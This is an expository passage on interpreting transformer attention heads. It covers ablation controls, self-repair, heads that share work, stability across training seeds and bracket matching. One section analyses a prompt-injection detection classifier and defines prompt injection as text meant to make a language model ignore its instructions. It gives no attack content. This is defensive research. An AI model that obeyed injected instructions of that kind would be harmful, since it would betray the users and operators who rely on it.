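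Taking the absolute value treats a head that helps and a head that hurts as equally important. That makes sense for deciding which heads to delete, which was Michel's purpose, but to explain one token, we would keep the sign.

Michel also removed BERT's heads one at a time, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Very few removals had any real effect on accuracy, and he concluded that most heads were redundant. By removing heads in order of their gradient scores, he could cut up to 60% of them without losing performance, depending on the task and the model.

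Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) used gradients as a first screen in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, a study of models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They looked at words whose translation depends on an earlier sentence, such as "it", which can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German. They computed gradients with respect to the attention weights between the ambiguous word and the word that settles its meaning. They then took the most promising heads, forced 99% of each head's attention onto the relevant word, and measured the change in accuracy. This screening reduced the computation by more than 96%.

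How well the screen worked depended on what they took the gradient of. They scored each ranking by average precision, where 1 means that every head that actually improved accuracy ranks above all the others. In one 1.7-billion-parameter model, using only the log-probability of the correct word scored 0.005, which is useless. Subtracting the log-probability of the best wrong word raised the score to 0.44. Their preferred measure, which also ignores cases where the correct word is already well ahead, reached 0.54. Nearly all of the improvement came from comparing the correct word with a wrong one, which direct contribution also needs for the same reason.

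Even 0.54 leaves many mistakes in the ranking, so the real intervention is still necessary. That intervention, which forces a head to attend to the right word, tests whether more attention would help, whereas ablation tests whether the attention the head already gave helped. Maka and colleagues also found that a head's average attention to the relevant word did not reliably track its effect on accuracy.

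### A control for ablation

Removing any six heads might lower accuracy, so a drop after removing six chosen heads doesn't show that those six were special. The usual safeguard is a matched-random control, which removes the same number of other heads from the same layers. Xu used this control in the 124-million-parameter model, testing it on 2,000 sequences that require induction. Xu chose the six heads by how many directions their outputs vary in.

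| Heads removed | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 322 |
| Six selected heads | 0.85% | 17 |
| Six random heads from the same layers | 10.6% | 212 |
| All heads in those layers | 0% | 0 |

Removing the selected heads caused a drop of 15.25 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the random control heads, so the effect was about 2.8 times as large. Xu reports "about 4×", which doesn't match these numbers.

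The control also reduced the model's accuracy by a third. Xu recommends at least five random draws when a control has a large effect, but describes the control effects in the study as small and relies on one draw. One draw can easily mislead here because three of the six selected heads are in layer 8, which leaves nine others to draw from, and one of those nine, L8H6, is an induction head by Xu's own screen. A random set of three had a one-in-three chance of including it. If it did, the control understates how much the selected heads differ from the others.

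The control gave a much clearer result in Xu's 51-million-parameter model. Removing four selected heads cut accuracy at recalling a code word from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four others from the same layer left it at 84.7%. Both removals slightly worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text, by similar amounts, so the selected heads weren't simply more important for everything.

A good result for a group of heads doesn't justify showing any one of them. When Xu removed the six heads of the larger model one at a time, removing each of the three induction heads caused a drop of between 5 and 10 points, while removing each of the three previous-token heads caused a drop of at most one point. A figure showing L1H9 as one of the six heads behind induction would describe the experiment accurately but mislead readers about that head's contribution.

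The small effect of these three heads is a little surprising, because induction depends on previous-token heads. This is probably because the model has several. L6H9, which puts nearly all of its attention on the previous token, was not among the six, although it ranks fifth by Xu's preferred version of the score. It may have kept supplying the information the induction heads use.

### Do different rules pick the same heads?

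Several researchers have combined direct contribution with other measures. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) propose an influence score for a 12-layer classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text written to make a language model ignore its instructions. For head h in layer k, the score is:

$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h} \times C_{k,h} \times \alpha_k$$

Δ is the head's direct contribution to "injection" minus its direct contribution to "benign", ignoring normalisation. C is the head's share of its layer's attention output, based on how much closer the head's output is to the layer's total than a zero vector is. α is the layer's share of what all the attention layers add to the residual stream.

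Multiplying by C partly counts a head's size twice, since a longer output already has a larger Δ. Suppose one head adds 1.0 to the score for "injection" and supplies 20% of its layer's output, and another adds 0.6 and supplies 40%. Their influence scores, before the layer weight, are 0.20 and 0.24. The second head ranks higher, but in a one-layer model removing the first would change the decision more. The extra factors help only if they capture something about later layers that Δ misses, which has to be tested by experiment.

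Bouger and colleagues tested this by removing six heads at a time from the classifier. They chose the heads by the full score, by Δ alone or by C alone, using either attacks or benign prompts that the classifier had labelled correctly. The test set had 30,000 prompts, about a third of them attacks.

| Prompts used to choose heads | Rule | Drop in F1 | Additional attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
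| Attacks | Full score | 0.014 | 257 |
| Attacks | Δ alone | 0.009 | 161 |
| Attacks | C alone | 0.007 | 117 |
| Benign | Full score | 0.009 | 138 |
| Benign | Δ alone | 0.015 | 273 |
| Benign | C alone | 0.009 | 130 |

The heads chosen by the full score were the most damaging on attacks, while those chosen by direct contribution alone were the most damaging on benign prompts, so neither rule is consistently better. The effects are also small, since 257 is under 3% of the attacks. The comparison doesn't include random heads, so we can't tell how much of the damage any six heads would have caused.

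Head L11H6 had the largest average influence towards "injection" in every category of prompt. On benign prompts, it also had the largest average influence towards "benign", because it pushed in different directions on different texts. So we can't tell from an average over many texts which way a head pushed on the particular text we want to explain.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, measured how often selection rules agree. They gave a half-billion-parameter model 32 mathematical word problems, once with a worked example that showed its reasoning and once with an example that gave only the answer. They then patched head outputs from the reasoning run into the answer-only run. One rule favoured heads that brought the full next-token distribution closer to that of the reasoning run, and another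 favoured heads that restored the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival.

For each problem, overlap is the number of heads both rules selected divided by the number that at least one selected. It averaged 56.4%. If each rule picked ten heads, sharing seven would give 54%. When the patched outputs came from a different problem, the heads chosen by the rival-based rule overlapped 44.2% with the original choice. With random numbers in place of real outputs, the overlap between the two rules was only 7.5%. So the overlap reflected something real, but the rules still disagreed about many individual heads. They agreed more about layers, at 69.9%.

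No single-head patch meaningfully moved the model towards the reasoning run, so this experiment does not support showing one head, whichever rule ranks it first.

Dura and colleagues also zeroed the selected heads to see whether the model needed them. With the reasoning prompt, the model normally solved 21 of the 32 problems. It solved none without the heads chosen by the probability-based rule, and 12 without the same number of random heads. With the answer-only prompt, it solved 10 normally, four without the selected heads and five without random ones. The drop from 10 to four is therefore weak evidence that the model needed the selected heads in particular, because zeroing random heads lowered the score by only one problem less.

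### Why a head that contributed can seem unimportant

Removing a component can do less damage than its direct contribution suggests, even though later components also lose its output. McGrath and colleagues found this in most layers of their 7-billion-parameter model when they removed one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. Later layers changed their own contributions in ways that made up for much of the loss, an effect known as self-repair. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

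Rushing and Nanda found it for individual heads too, in models from several families. They define it as the difference between what happens to the logit and what the head's direct contribution predicts:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The head would then look less than half as important when ranked by ablation as when ranked by direct contribution.

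How much the model compensates for a removed head varies so much between tokens that we can't correct for it with a standard percentage. For some heads with substantial direct contributions, Rushing and Nanda saw no clear relationship between the contribution to a token and the effect of removing the head. Sometimes the token's logit even rose after they removed a helpful head. The model didn't seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token and induction heads, but Rushing and Nanda describe this evidence as anecdotal.

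Part of the effect is only arithmetic. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If s is the divisor before removal and s′ the divisor after, and no later component responds, the change is:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

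Suppose the logit is 12, the head contributes 0.5, and ablating the head shrinks the divisor so that s/s′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, which is little more than half the expected loss of 0.5, although no other head's output changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, a figure they call rough. Holding the divisor fixed during ablation removes this part of the problem.

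The rest comes from later components. A later head may start doing what the removed head did, or a later component may have been cancelling part of the head's output and stop once that output is gone. In Rushing and Nanda's example of cancellation, one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by adding −0.7x, so removing the first lowers the logit by only 0.3x. They found individual neurons in the last feed-forward layer that behave like this.

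The best-known case of takeover is in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Three heads normally copy the correct name, and researchers have identified eight backups that copy it when those three are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ablation can find the backups. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model placed a backup above an ordinary head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main three were removed raised this to 94%.

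One early explanation for backups was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a model and so favors having spares. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout and still repaired itself. Rushing and Nanda report that the backups also copy names in ordinary text when nothing is missing, so they may not really be spares.

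*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions the takeover account more directly. It argues that heads already oppose each other in the intact model, and that removing one exposes this opposition rather than triggering a repair. On the same name task, it identifies seven heads that fit this description, all of which act as counterweights.

This distinction affects which number we should use to choose the head. If a later head takes over only after the removal, the removed head's direct contribution is the better measure of its effect on the original text. If a later component was already cancelling the head's output, the direct contribution overstates the head's effect, and the smaller drop after ablation is a more accurate measure. We can tell the cases apart by measuring the later component's direct contribution before and after the removal. In a takeover, it goes from near zero to positive,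 while in a cancellation it goes from negative towards zero.

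## What if several heads share the work?

When several heads contribute, a good explanation includes all of them and how much each contributes. A heatmap of the largest contributor can still be a fair illustration, but it omits part of the computation, and testing heads one at a time may not reveal how much. For some tasks, no single head could produce the right predictions.

### A task that needs two heads

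A small hand-built example shows how this can happen. The text is always ACQT, ADQF, BCQF or BDQT, and the model reads the first three characters and predicts the fourth. Knowing only one of those three characters leaves T and F equally likely. C, for instance, appears in one string that ends in T and one that ends in F. The first two characters together determine the fourth.

A one-layer model with two heads can solve the task. For each head and token, the table gives the pre-softmax attention score from Q and the amount the head would add to T's lead over F if it attended only to that token.

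| Source token | Head 1 score | Head 1 effect | Head 2 score | Head 2 effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| D | 0 | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Q | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

On "ACQ", head 1 gives C more than 0.999 of its attention and adds 4 to T's lead over F. Head 2 gives almost all its attention to A and adds nothing. A lead of 4 makes T about 98% likely. On "BCQ", head 1 attends to B and adds nothing, while head 2 attends to C and puts F ahead by 4. Without head 2, the model would still be right on strings that start with A, but would give T and F equal probability on strings that start with B.

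Direct contribution would correctly pick head 1 on "ACQ", since head 1 supplies the whole lead. But head 1's heatmap would show nearly all the attention on C and suggest that C leads to T, although C leads to F in "BCQ". The first letter matters because head 1 would have attended to B if B had been the first letter, and a heatmap of "ACQ" can't show that.

No choice of weights would let one head do this alone. With s_j for the head's score at position j, v_j for its effect there, and d for the amount the direct path from Q adds, T's lead over F is:

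$$\text{lead} = d + \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}(v_j + d)}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the lead depends on the numerator, which is a sum of one term per token (z_A, z_B and so on). "ACQ" and "BDQ" should give T, so z_A + z_C + z_Q and z_B + z_D + z_Q must both be positive. "ADQ" and "BCQ" should give F, so z_A + z_D + z_Q and z_B + z_C + z_Q must both be negative. But both pairs add up to the same total, which can't be positive and negative at once. Two heads avoid the contradiction because each has its own denominator.

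The same argument rules out any collection of separate rules like "if *keep* came earlier and the current word is *in*, raise *mind*". Elhage and colleagues described one-layer models this way. Each rule adds a fixed amount for one earlier token. A real head can do more because the attention it gives one source position also depends on the other positions.

### Four heads that recall a code word

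Heads share work in trained models too. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model, which has eight layers of 16 heads, on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. About a tenth of the training examples contained a recall task, in which a secret code was followed by other text and then a request for the code. The code was always one of 512 single-token words.

The next table shows accuracy on 2,000 recall examples after 4,000 training steps. The last column gives each head's average attention to the code word when the model has to repeat it.

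| Heads removed | Accuracy | Drop in points | Attention to the code word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | | |
| L0H3 | 83.1% | 1.2 | 0.146 |
| L0H6 | 80.7% | 3.6 | 0.139 |
| L0H14 | 77.2% | 7.1 | 0.228 |
| L0H15 | 59.6% | 24.7 | 0.268 |
| All four | 15.1% | 69.2 | |
| Four others from the same layer | 84.7% | −0.4 | |
| All 16 first-layer heads | 12.9% | 71.4 | |

For this step, a caption in the paper gives about 96% for the model with the four heads and about 20% without them, but two tables both give 84.3% and 15.1%.

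The four separate drops add up to 36.6 points, about half the joint drop. Heads in one layer work in parallel, so removing L0H15 doesn't change what the other three output. The extra damage must come from how the rest of the model uses the four heads' outputs together.

Part of the reason may be that accuracy only measures whether the right token came first. Suppose three heads add 3, 2 and 2 to the right token's lead, and everything else in the model puts a rival ahead by 3.5. The right token then leads by 3.5. Removing any one head leaves it ahead by at least 0.5, so each head seems to have no effect, but removing any two puts the rival ahead. Measuring the change in the lead would avoid this problem, though self-repair in later layers could still hide some of each head's effect.

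Xu concludes that none of the four heads is sufficient alone. The experiment doesn't test that, because removing one head shows only whether the model needs it. To test whether L0H15 is sufficient, we would have to keep it and remove the other three. We also can't tell whether the full drop requires removing all four. Removing L0H3 alone has so little effect that removing the other three might cause almost the full drop.

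L0H15 would be the natural choice for a figure because it ranks first in both attention and effect. But it gives the code word only 27% of its attention, and the model still answers most questions correctly without it. First-layer heads read token embeddings before any other head has added context, so L0H15 can't detect that a word followed "the secret code is". It presumably picks out the code word because all the codes come from one fixed list.

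The division of work also changed during training. After 800 steps, accuracy was 98.2%. Removing the four heads reduced it to 39.6%, while removing the whole first layer reduced it to 13.5%, so other first-layer heads must have been contributing. By step 4,000, those other heads contributed almost nothing.

### Behaviours spread over heads that also do other things

The four recall heads all attend to the same word. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that heads can share work in a more complicated way, with one attention behaviour spread over several heads that also take part in other behaviours. This differs from polysemanticity, in which one head does several unrelated things but may do each of them without other heads.

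This invented example adds "keep … on track" to two phrases from Elhage and colleagues, "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". In it, a one-layer model has two heads, and the table shows what each head adds to three logits when it attends fully to "keep".

| | mind | bay | track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 6 |

From "in", only head 1 attends to "keep", so "mind" scores highest. From "at", only head 2 does, so "bay" scores highest. From "on", both heads do, and "track" scores highest with 6, although each head alone would favour a different word. The two heads therefore produce all three phrases, without a separate head for the third.

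Both heads add 3 to the logit of "track", so ranking them by direct contribution doesn't show which one produced it. With "mind" as the rival token, head 1 scores −1 and head 2 scores 3. With "bay" as the rival, head 1 scores 3 and head 2 scores −1.

The hypothesis came from an artificial model that Anthropic trained on patterns of this kind. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that a head's copying half can't select the phrase that fits the text when several begin with "keep". A model with more such phrases than heads therefore can't give each phrase its own head, and may use superposition instead.

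In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for attention superposition in an 18-layer language model. They work at Anthropic, and they ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. They trained a second network, called a multitoken transcoder, to imitate an attention layer in three steps:

1. At each source position, an encoder turns the residual stream into features, only a few of which are active at a time.
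2. Each feature moves to later positions along its own attention map, which is a weighted sum of the heads' maps. The weights form the feature's head loading vector, which the network learns.
3. At each destination, a decoder turns the features that arrive there into a prediction of the layer's output.

These networks had 100,000 features. For comparison, Jermyn and colleagues trained versions in which each feature could use only one head. These versions usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Their features also looked less coherent and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers describe this as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

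Some of the gap was built into the comparison, because a network that can mix heads can also put all of a feature's weight on one head. In principle, it should never do worse than the restricted version. The result also doesn't show whether the heads are in superposition, which would require them to take part in other behaviours as well, or simply duplicate each other. The transcoder's induction features relied mainly on heads already known to do induction, and when several heads do nearly the same job, a feature limited to one of them will fit the layer less well.

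The researchers also made a comparison closer to explaining a single prediction. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that finds features without looking at how attention moves them. In each context, they ran each feature through whichever head moved it most. The transcoder's features looked somewhat cleaner, "but not hugely so". The gap was small this time even though each autoencoder feature used only one head per context, which suggests that choosing a head for each text loses less than assigning one permanently. The evidence is weak, because the researchers judged the features by eye and the two networks had learned different features.

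Heads may also share work across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and compared it with two separate ones. At the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the other two combined. They consider this significant evidence of representations that span layers. But a joint autoencoder would also need about half as many if both layers read the same information from the residual stream, so the result doesn't establish that heads in the two layers work together on one behaviour.

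### Does a head's role depend on the other heads?

If heads can stand in for one another, a head may matter only when certain others are missing. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) tested this in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, far larger than GPT-2 small. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They adjusted all the gates together to make the correct text as likely as possible, keeping the model's weights fixed.

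They then continued from those gates twice, once with a slight pressure towards 1 (open) and once towards 0 (closed). A head helps with the task if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close, and hinders it if the gate stays closed despite the pressure to open. If the gate follows the pressure both times, the head makes little difference, given how the other gates are set.

Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting ten times for each model and task, using different random starting points but the same model. The table shows the range across the four models.

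| Task | Heads that helped in all ten runs | Heads that helped in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

On grammar, about 26% of heads helped in a typical run. If they had been the same heads every time, both columns would show about 26%. If they had been a random set each time, almost no heads would have helped in all ten runs, and about 95% would have helped at least once. The actual figures are much closer to the random case. On mathematics, more heads helped consistently across runs.

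Some heads helped in one run and hindered in another. On grammar, 68–73% of heads helped in at least one run, and 51–59% hindered in at least one. These shares add up to more than 100% in every model, so at least 19–29% of heads must have done both.

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that overlap little and can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Some of the variation may come from the fitting procedure, which can produce different gates for reasons unrelated to the model. But the labels did predict the effects of changing individual gates. Switching off a run's helpful heads, with most of its other gates unchanged, made the correct text less likely, and switching off its hindering heads made it more likely.

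Whether a task is presented through examples or a written instruction can also change which heads it needs. In a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Nam and colleagues fitted gates that kept the ability to learn a task from examples but removed the ability to follow an instruction for the same task. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth, turning singular nouns into plurals. Accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with an instruction fell from 98% to 0%. Gates meant to do the reverse separated the two abilities less cleanly, cutting accuracy with examples to 0% but also accuracy with instructions to 21%.

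### Adding up the effects of single heads

In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) provide a test of whether results measured one head at a time can be added up, using a 124-million-parameter model with 144 heads. They wanted to speed up training by giving some heads a fixed attention map, the average of the head's maps over many texts. This is a milder change than ablation because the head still copies from the current text, although the positions it attends to no longer depend on the words.

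One set contained the 36 heads whose attention varied least between texts. Another contained the 36 heads whose replacement changed the direction of the residual stream least. The two sets shared 23 heads. The table shows the percentage increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Change | Least varied attention | Least change to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing one head, on average | 0.058% | 0.033% |
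| Replacing all 36 together | 5.092% | 4.136% |
| After 2,500 more training updates | 0.665% | 0.792% |

Thirty-six separate increases of 0.033% would add up to about 1.2%, but the joint increase was more than three times as large. For the other set, the joint increase was more than twice the sum of the separate increases. These ratios are rough because the single and joint measurements used different texts.

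The set that did less harm per head in single-head tests ended up worse after further training. Li and colleagues say that this may reflect interactions between the heads, the model's adaptation to the change, or both. Someone explaining a finished model doesn't train it further, so the results before the extra updates are more relevant. In those results, the same set also did less harm as a whole, so the single-head tests correctly predicted which set would do less harm but greatly underestimated the harm it would do.

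### When one head does most of the work

Some behaviours do seem to come mostly from one head. The clearest candidates are the three nearly perfect previous-token heads that Xu found: L6H9 in the 124-million-parameter model, L3H2 in Pythia 160M and L5H2 in Pythia 410M. A heatmap of one sentence would show fairly well where any of them usually attends.

But these heads aren't the only ones that attend to the previous token. Of the 30 heads that Xu ranked highest in each of the three models, nine, nine and 14 had the previous-token label. The extreme scores show that one head has the purest pattern, but they don't measure how much worse the model would do without it.

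Ablations give better evidence of concentration, and they often point to two or three heads instead of one. In Pythia 160M, removing two of the 144 heads cut accuracy on Xu's induction test from 4.7% to 0.05%. In OLMo 1B, removing two of the 256 heads cut accuracy from 1.00% to 0.05%, while removing random heads from the same layers didn't lower it. The number of correct answers is small, however, with OLMo falling from 20 to one on 2,000 sequences.

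### Reporting a set and its shares

The set should be large enough that removing it eliminates most of the behaviour, while removing a matched random set of heads eliminates much less. The intact Pythia 410M got 74 of Xu's 2,000 induction sequences right. Removing three heads left 17 correct, removing eight left two, and removing 11 left none. The last three heads account for only two correct answers, so including them in the set makes little difference.

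For a single token in a one-layer model, each head's share can be calculated as its direct contribution divided by the total from all heads. In the "door" example, H4 and H3 together supply 85% of what the heads add to the logit, and a figure could show both. When the token is compared with a rival, some contributions may be negative, so amounts are clearer than percentages.

Single ablations make poor shares because they needn't add up to the joint effect. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the members of a group, always do. Let v(S) be the model's performance when only the heads in S are present from a group of N heads. A head's share is the improvement from adding it, averaged over all N! orders in which the heads could join:

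$$\phi_h = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(S \cup \{h\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here S is the set of heads that joined before h. In the earlier example, where three heads added 3, 2 and 2 to the right token's lead, any two were enough for a correct answer. The head that joins second therefore makes the answer correct. Each head joins second in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit for accuracy. Their shares of the lead are 43%, 29% and 29%. Both sets of shares are correct, so a caption has to state whether it shows shares of accuracy or of the lead.

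Exact Shapley values require testing every combination of heads, which takes 16 runs for the four recall heads. Xu's table covers six of these: no heads removed, each head removed alone, and all four removed. It lacks the ten runs that remove two or three heads, which would show how far the heads can replace one another. A group of 20 heads has over a million combinations, so researchers would have to estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders in which the heads can be removed.

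Head loading vectors give another kind of share, which describes a behaviour across many texts. A feature might draw on one head with a weight of 0.6 and another with 0.3. Weights can also be negative, so they don't always work as percentages. Jermyn and colleagues often found features that combined attention to the current token with negative attention to the previous one.

A head's share also applies only within the chosen set. In Pythia 1B, removing three induction heads cut accuracy on the induction test from 4.05% to 0.25%, and removing a separate set of eight previous-token heads cut it to zero. Each set seems to account for nearly the whole behaviour because the induction heads need information that the previous-token heads supply. The two effects add up to almost 200% of the original accuracy, so a report should describe the sets as two steps of one process.

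For the code-word model, a caption could read: "Four first-layer heads recall the code word. Removing all four cuts accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, and removing just one cuts it by 1 to 25 points, depending on the head. The map shows L0H15, the head whose removal alone cuts accuracy the most."

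## Would a retrained copy of the model use the same head?

A retrained copy would probably not use the same head. Even with the same design and training data, a new seed (the random starting point of training) can place the computation in another layer or produce a different attention pattern. An explanation of one copy can still be correct, but it may not apply to another.

### One model or all such models

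The claim that L0H15 helps this model recall the code word is about one set of trained weights. Ablations of that model can support it, and nothing in another copy could refute it. A broader claim, such as that models of this design recall code words with first-layer heads, covers every copy that training might produce, so it requires agreement between copies trained with different seeds, not just careful study of one.

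A retrained copy could have a similar head in the same layer or in a different one. Head numbers are arbitrary, so a matching number doesn't count as agreement. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared previous-token heads across seeds of several small models. The heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied considerably, which supports a claim about when such heads form but not about which layer they form in.

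Xu continued training the 124-million-parameter model on a second collection of English web text, rather than retraining it from scratch. The same five heads passed the induction threshold before and after. The first collection was also English web text and the extra training was short, so different text or longer training might have changed which heads passed.

### Six copies of the code-word model

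Xu trained the code-word model from six seeds. For each head, Xu tracked the number of directions in which its output varied across texts, and picked the heads where this number changed most during training.

| Seed | Heads picked |
|---|---|
| 42 | L0H3, L0H6, L0H14, L0H15 |
| 271 | L6H1, L6H10, L7H9, L7H15 |
| 149 | L6H2, L6H5, L6H6, L6H7, L7H13 |
| 256 | L5H10, L6H2, L6H4, L7H6, L7H13 |
| 123 | L5H5, L6H5, L6H11, L7H2, L7H4, L7H13 |
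| 314 | L5H7, L5H14, L5H15, L7H0, L7H5 |

The picks are all in the first layer in seed 42 and all in the last three layers in the other five seeds. Someone who trained only seed 42 would have reported a result that none of the other five seeds share. Six copies are too few to tell how rare first-layer picks are, since the true share of copies with late picks could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to over 99%.

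Some head numbers recur, such as L7H13, which is picked in three seeds. There are five matches if we count every pair of seeds that share a head. We would expect 5.1 if the head numbers were chosen at random within each layer, so the matches are no evidence that the seeds agree.

Xu then removed each of the first two seeds' picks from both copies. The table shows accuracy at recalling the code word.

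| Heads removed | Seed 42, step 4,000 | Seed 271, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| Seed 42's picks | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| Seed 271's picks | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads from layers 6 and 7 | 84.4% | 51.8% |

The two copies, seeds 42 and 271, do the task differently. Seed 42 hardly uses its late layers. Removing all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 lowered its accuracy by less than two points at step 4,000 and by about five at step 10,000. Seed 271 needs some late heads, since removing its four picked heads halved its accuracy, while removing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

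The first-layer results are harder to interpret because Xu's paper describes them inconsistently. A figure caption says that removing another seed's heads has no effect, but in the table, removing seed 42's heads cut seed 271's accuracy from 52.6% to 25.1%, slightly more than removing the heads picked for seed 271 did. Xu concludes from the table that both copies use the same four first-layer heads.

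That would be an unlikely coincidence, since heads are numbered arbitrarily and there are 1,820 ways to choose four from 16. More likely, many first-layer heads in seed 271 contribute to the task, or removing any four of them damages something that later heads depend on. Removing four other first-layer heads would test this, but Xu's control for seed 271 removes heads only from layers 6 and 7.

Xu's method may also have missed important heads in seed 271. The heads it picked there scored between 9 and 11 on the measure, compared with about 20 to 23 in seed 42. Xu says no first-layer head in seed 271 scored above 11, so other heads may have scored as high as the ones picked. The list of picks may therefore make the six copies look more different than they are.

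Xu also reports that seed 271 scored 66% on a harder test, with longer gaps and distracting words, while seed 42 scored 33%. But in another of Xu's tables, seed 42 scores 93.9% on the harder test at step 800 and 22.1% at step 4,000. Because scores can change this much during training, the comparison is weak evidence about which circuit generalises better.

### Measuring stability over many copies

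Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared far more copies. They trained 50 of each of their designs with two, four or eight layers, and five of each GPT-2 small design. To score a head's stability, they took four steps:

1. They ran two copies on the same 100 prompts.
2. They compared the head's attention map with the map of every head in the same layer of the other copy, and averaged the similarity over the prompts.
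3. They kept the highest average, which identifies the best match.
4. They repeated this with every other copy and averaged the results.

With N copies, P prompts and A for an attention map written out as one long vector, the score for head h is:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\cos\big(A_h(p),\, A^{n}_{g}(p)\big)$$

Here g runs over the heads in the same layer of copy n, so the score doesn't depend on head numbers.

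In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the last layer. The dip was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly, and most heads still matched best with heads at a similar depth. Scores also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so testing only short prompts could make heads look more stable than they are.

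A score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of heads recur. Attention weights are never negative, and two heads that both attend mostly to the first token will score as similar even if the rest of their attention goes to different tokens. Suppose one head gives 0.8 to the first token and 0.2 to "key", while another gives 0.8 to the first token and 0.2 to "opens". Their attention rows have a cosine similarity of 0.94.

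Heads in the early and late layers also resembled other heads in their own layer more than middle-layer heads did. A good match is easier to find among similar heads, which may explain part of the higher stability in those layers. The score also leaves out what a head copies.

Bali and colleagues report that unstable heads in deeper layers became more important than other heads in the same layer. Choosing the head with the largest effect there may therefore favor one that is less likely to recur in a retrained copy. They also found that weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, made heads substantially more stable. A claim about a type of model should therefore specify how the models were trained as well as their design.

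### Many ways to match brackets

Models trained from different random seeds can differ because a task can have many good solutions. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed this for bracket matching, where "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not, because each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open.

The obvious solution is to attend to that open bracket, and earlier researchers had reported heads that do this. Wen and colleagues asked whether a model has to work this way. They analysed a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, and assumed that the first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth (the number of brackets open at that point).

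They proved that the second head needs to satisfy only a balance condition. A pair of brackets that has already closed shouldn't affect later predictions, so what the head copies from the opening bracket must cancel what it copies from the closing one. With s for the attention scores before softmax and v for the copied vectors:

$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}\,v_{\text{open}} + e^{s_{\text{close}}}\,v_{\text{close}} = 0$$

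The bracket at the query position can affect the scores but not the copied vectors. The two terms therefore cancel every time only if the difference between the two scores is the same for every closing bracket at that position. This condition doesn't require the head to give the last open bracket more attention than any other.

A perfect model must meet this condition because inserting the same matched pair into a text repeatedly doesn't change the correct answer. If each pair left even a small remainder, the remainders would add up and eventually outweigh the information about the open bracket, and the model would fail on long enough texts.

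Uniform attention satisfies the condition because all the scores are equal and their difference is always zero. Consider "[()" after a start token. Suppose the head copies nothing from the start token, a vector **a** from "[", a vector **b** from "(" and −**b** from ")". With a weight of 0.25 on each position, its output is:

$$0.25\,(0 + \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b} - \mathbf{b}) = 0.25\,\mathbf{a}$$

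Only the vector for the open "[" remains. Normalisation removes the factor of 0.25, and the feed-forward network can use **a** to determine that the next closing bracket must be "]". If several brackets were open, their vectors would all remain, and the network would use the current depth to find the last one opened. The head's heatmap would be completely flat, even though the model would solve the task perfectly.

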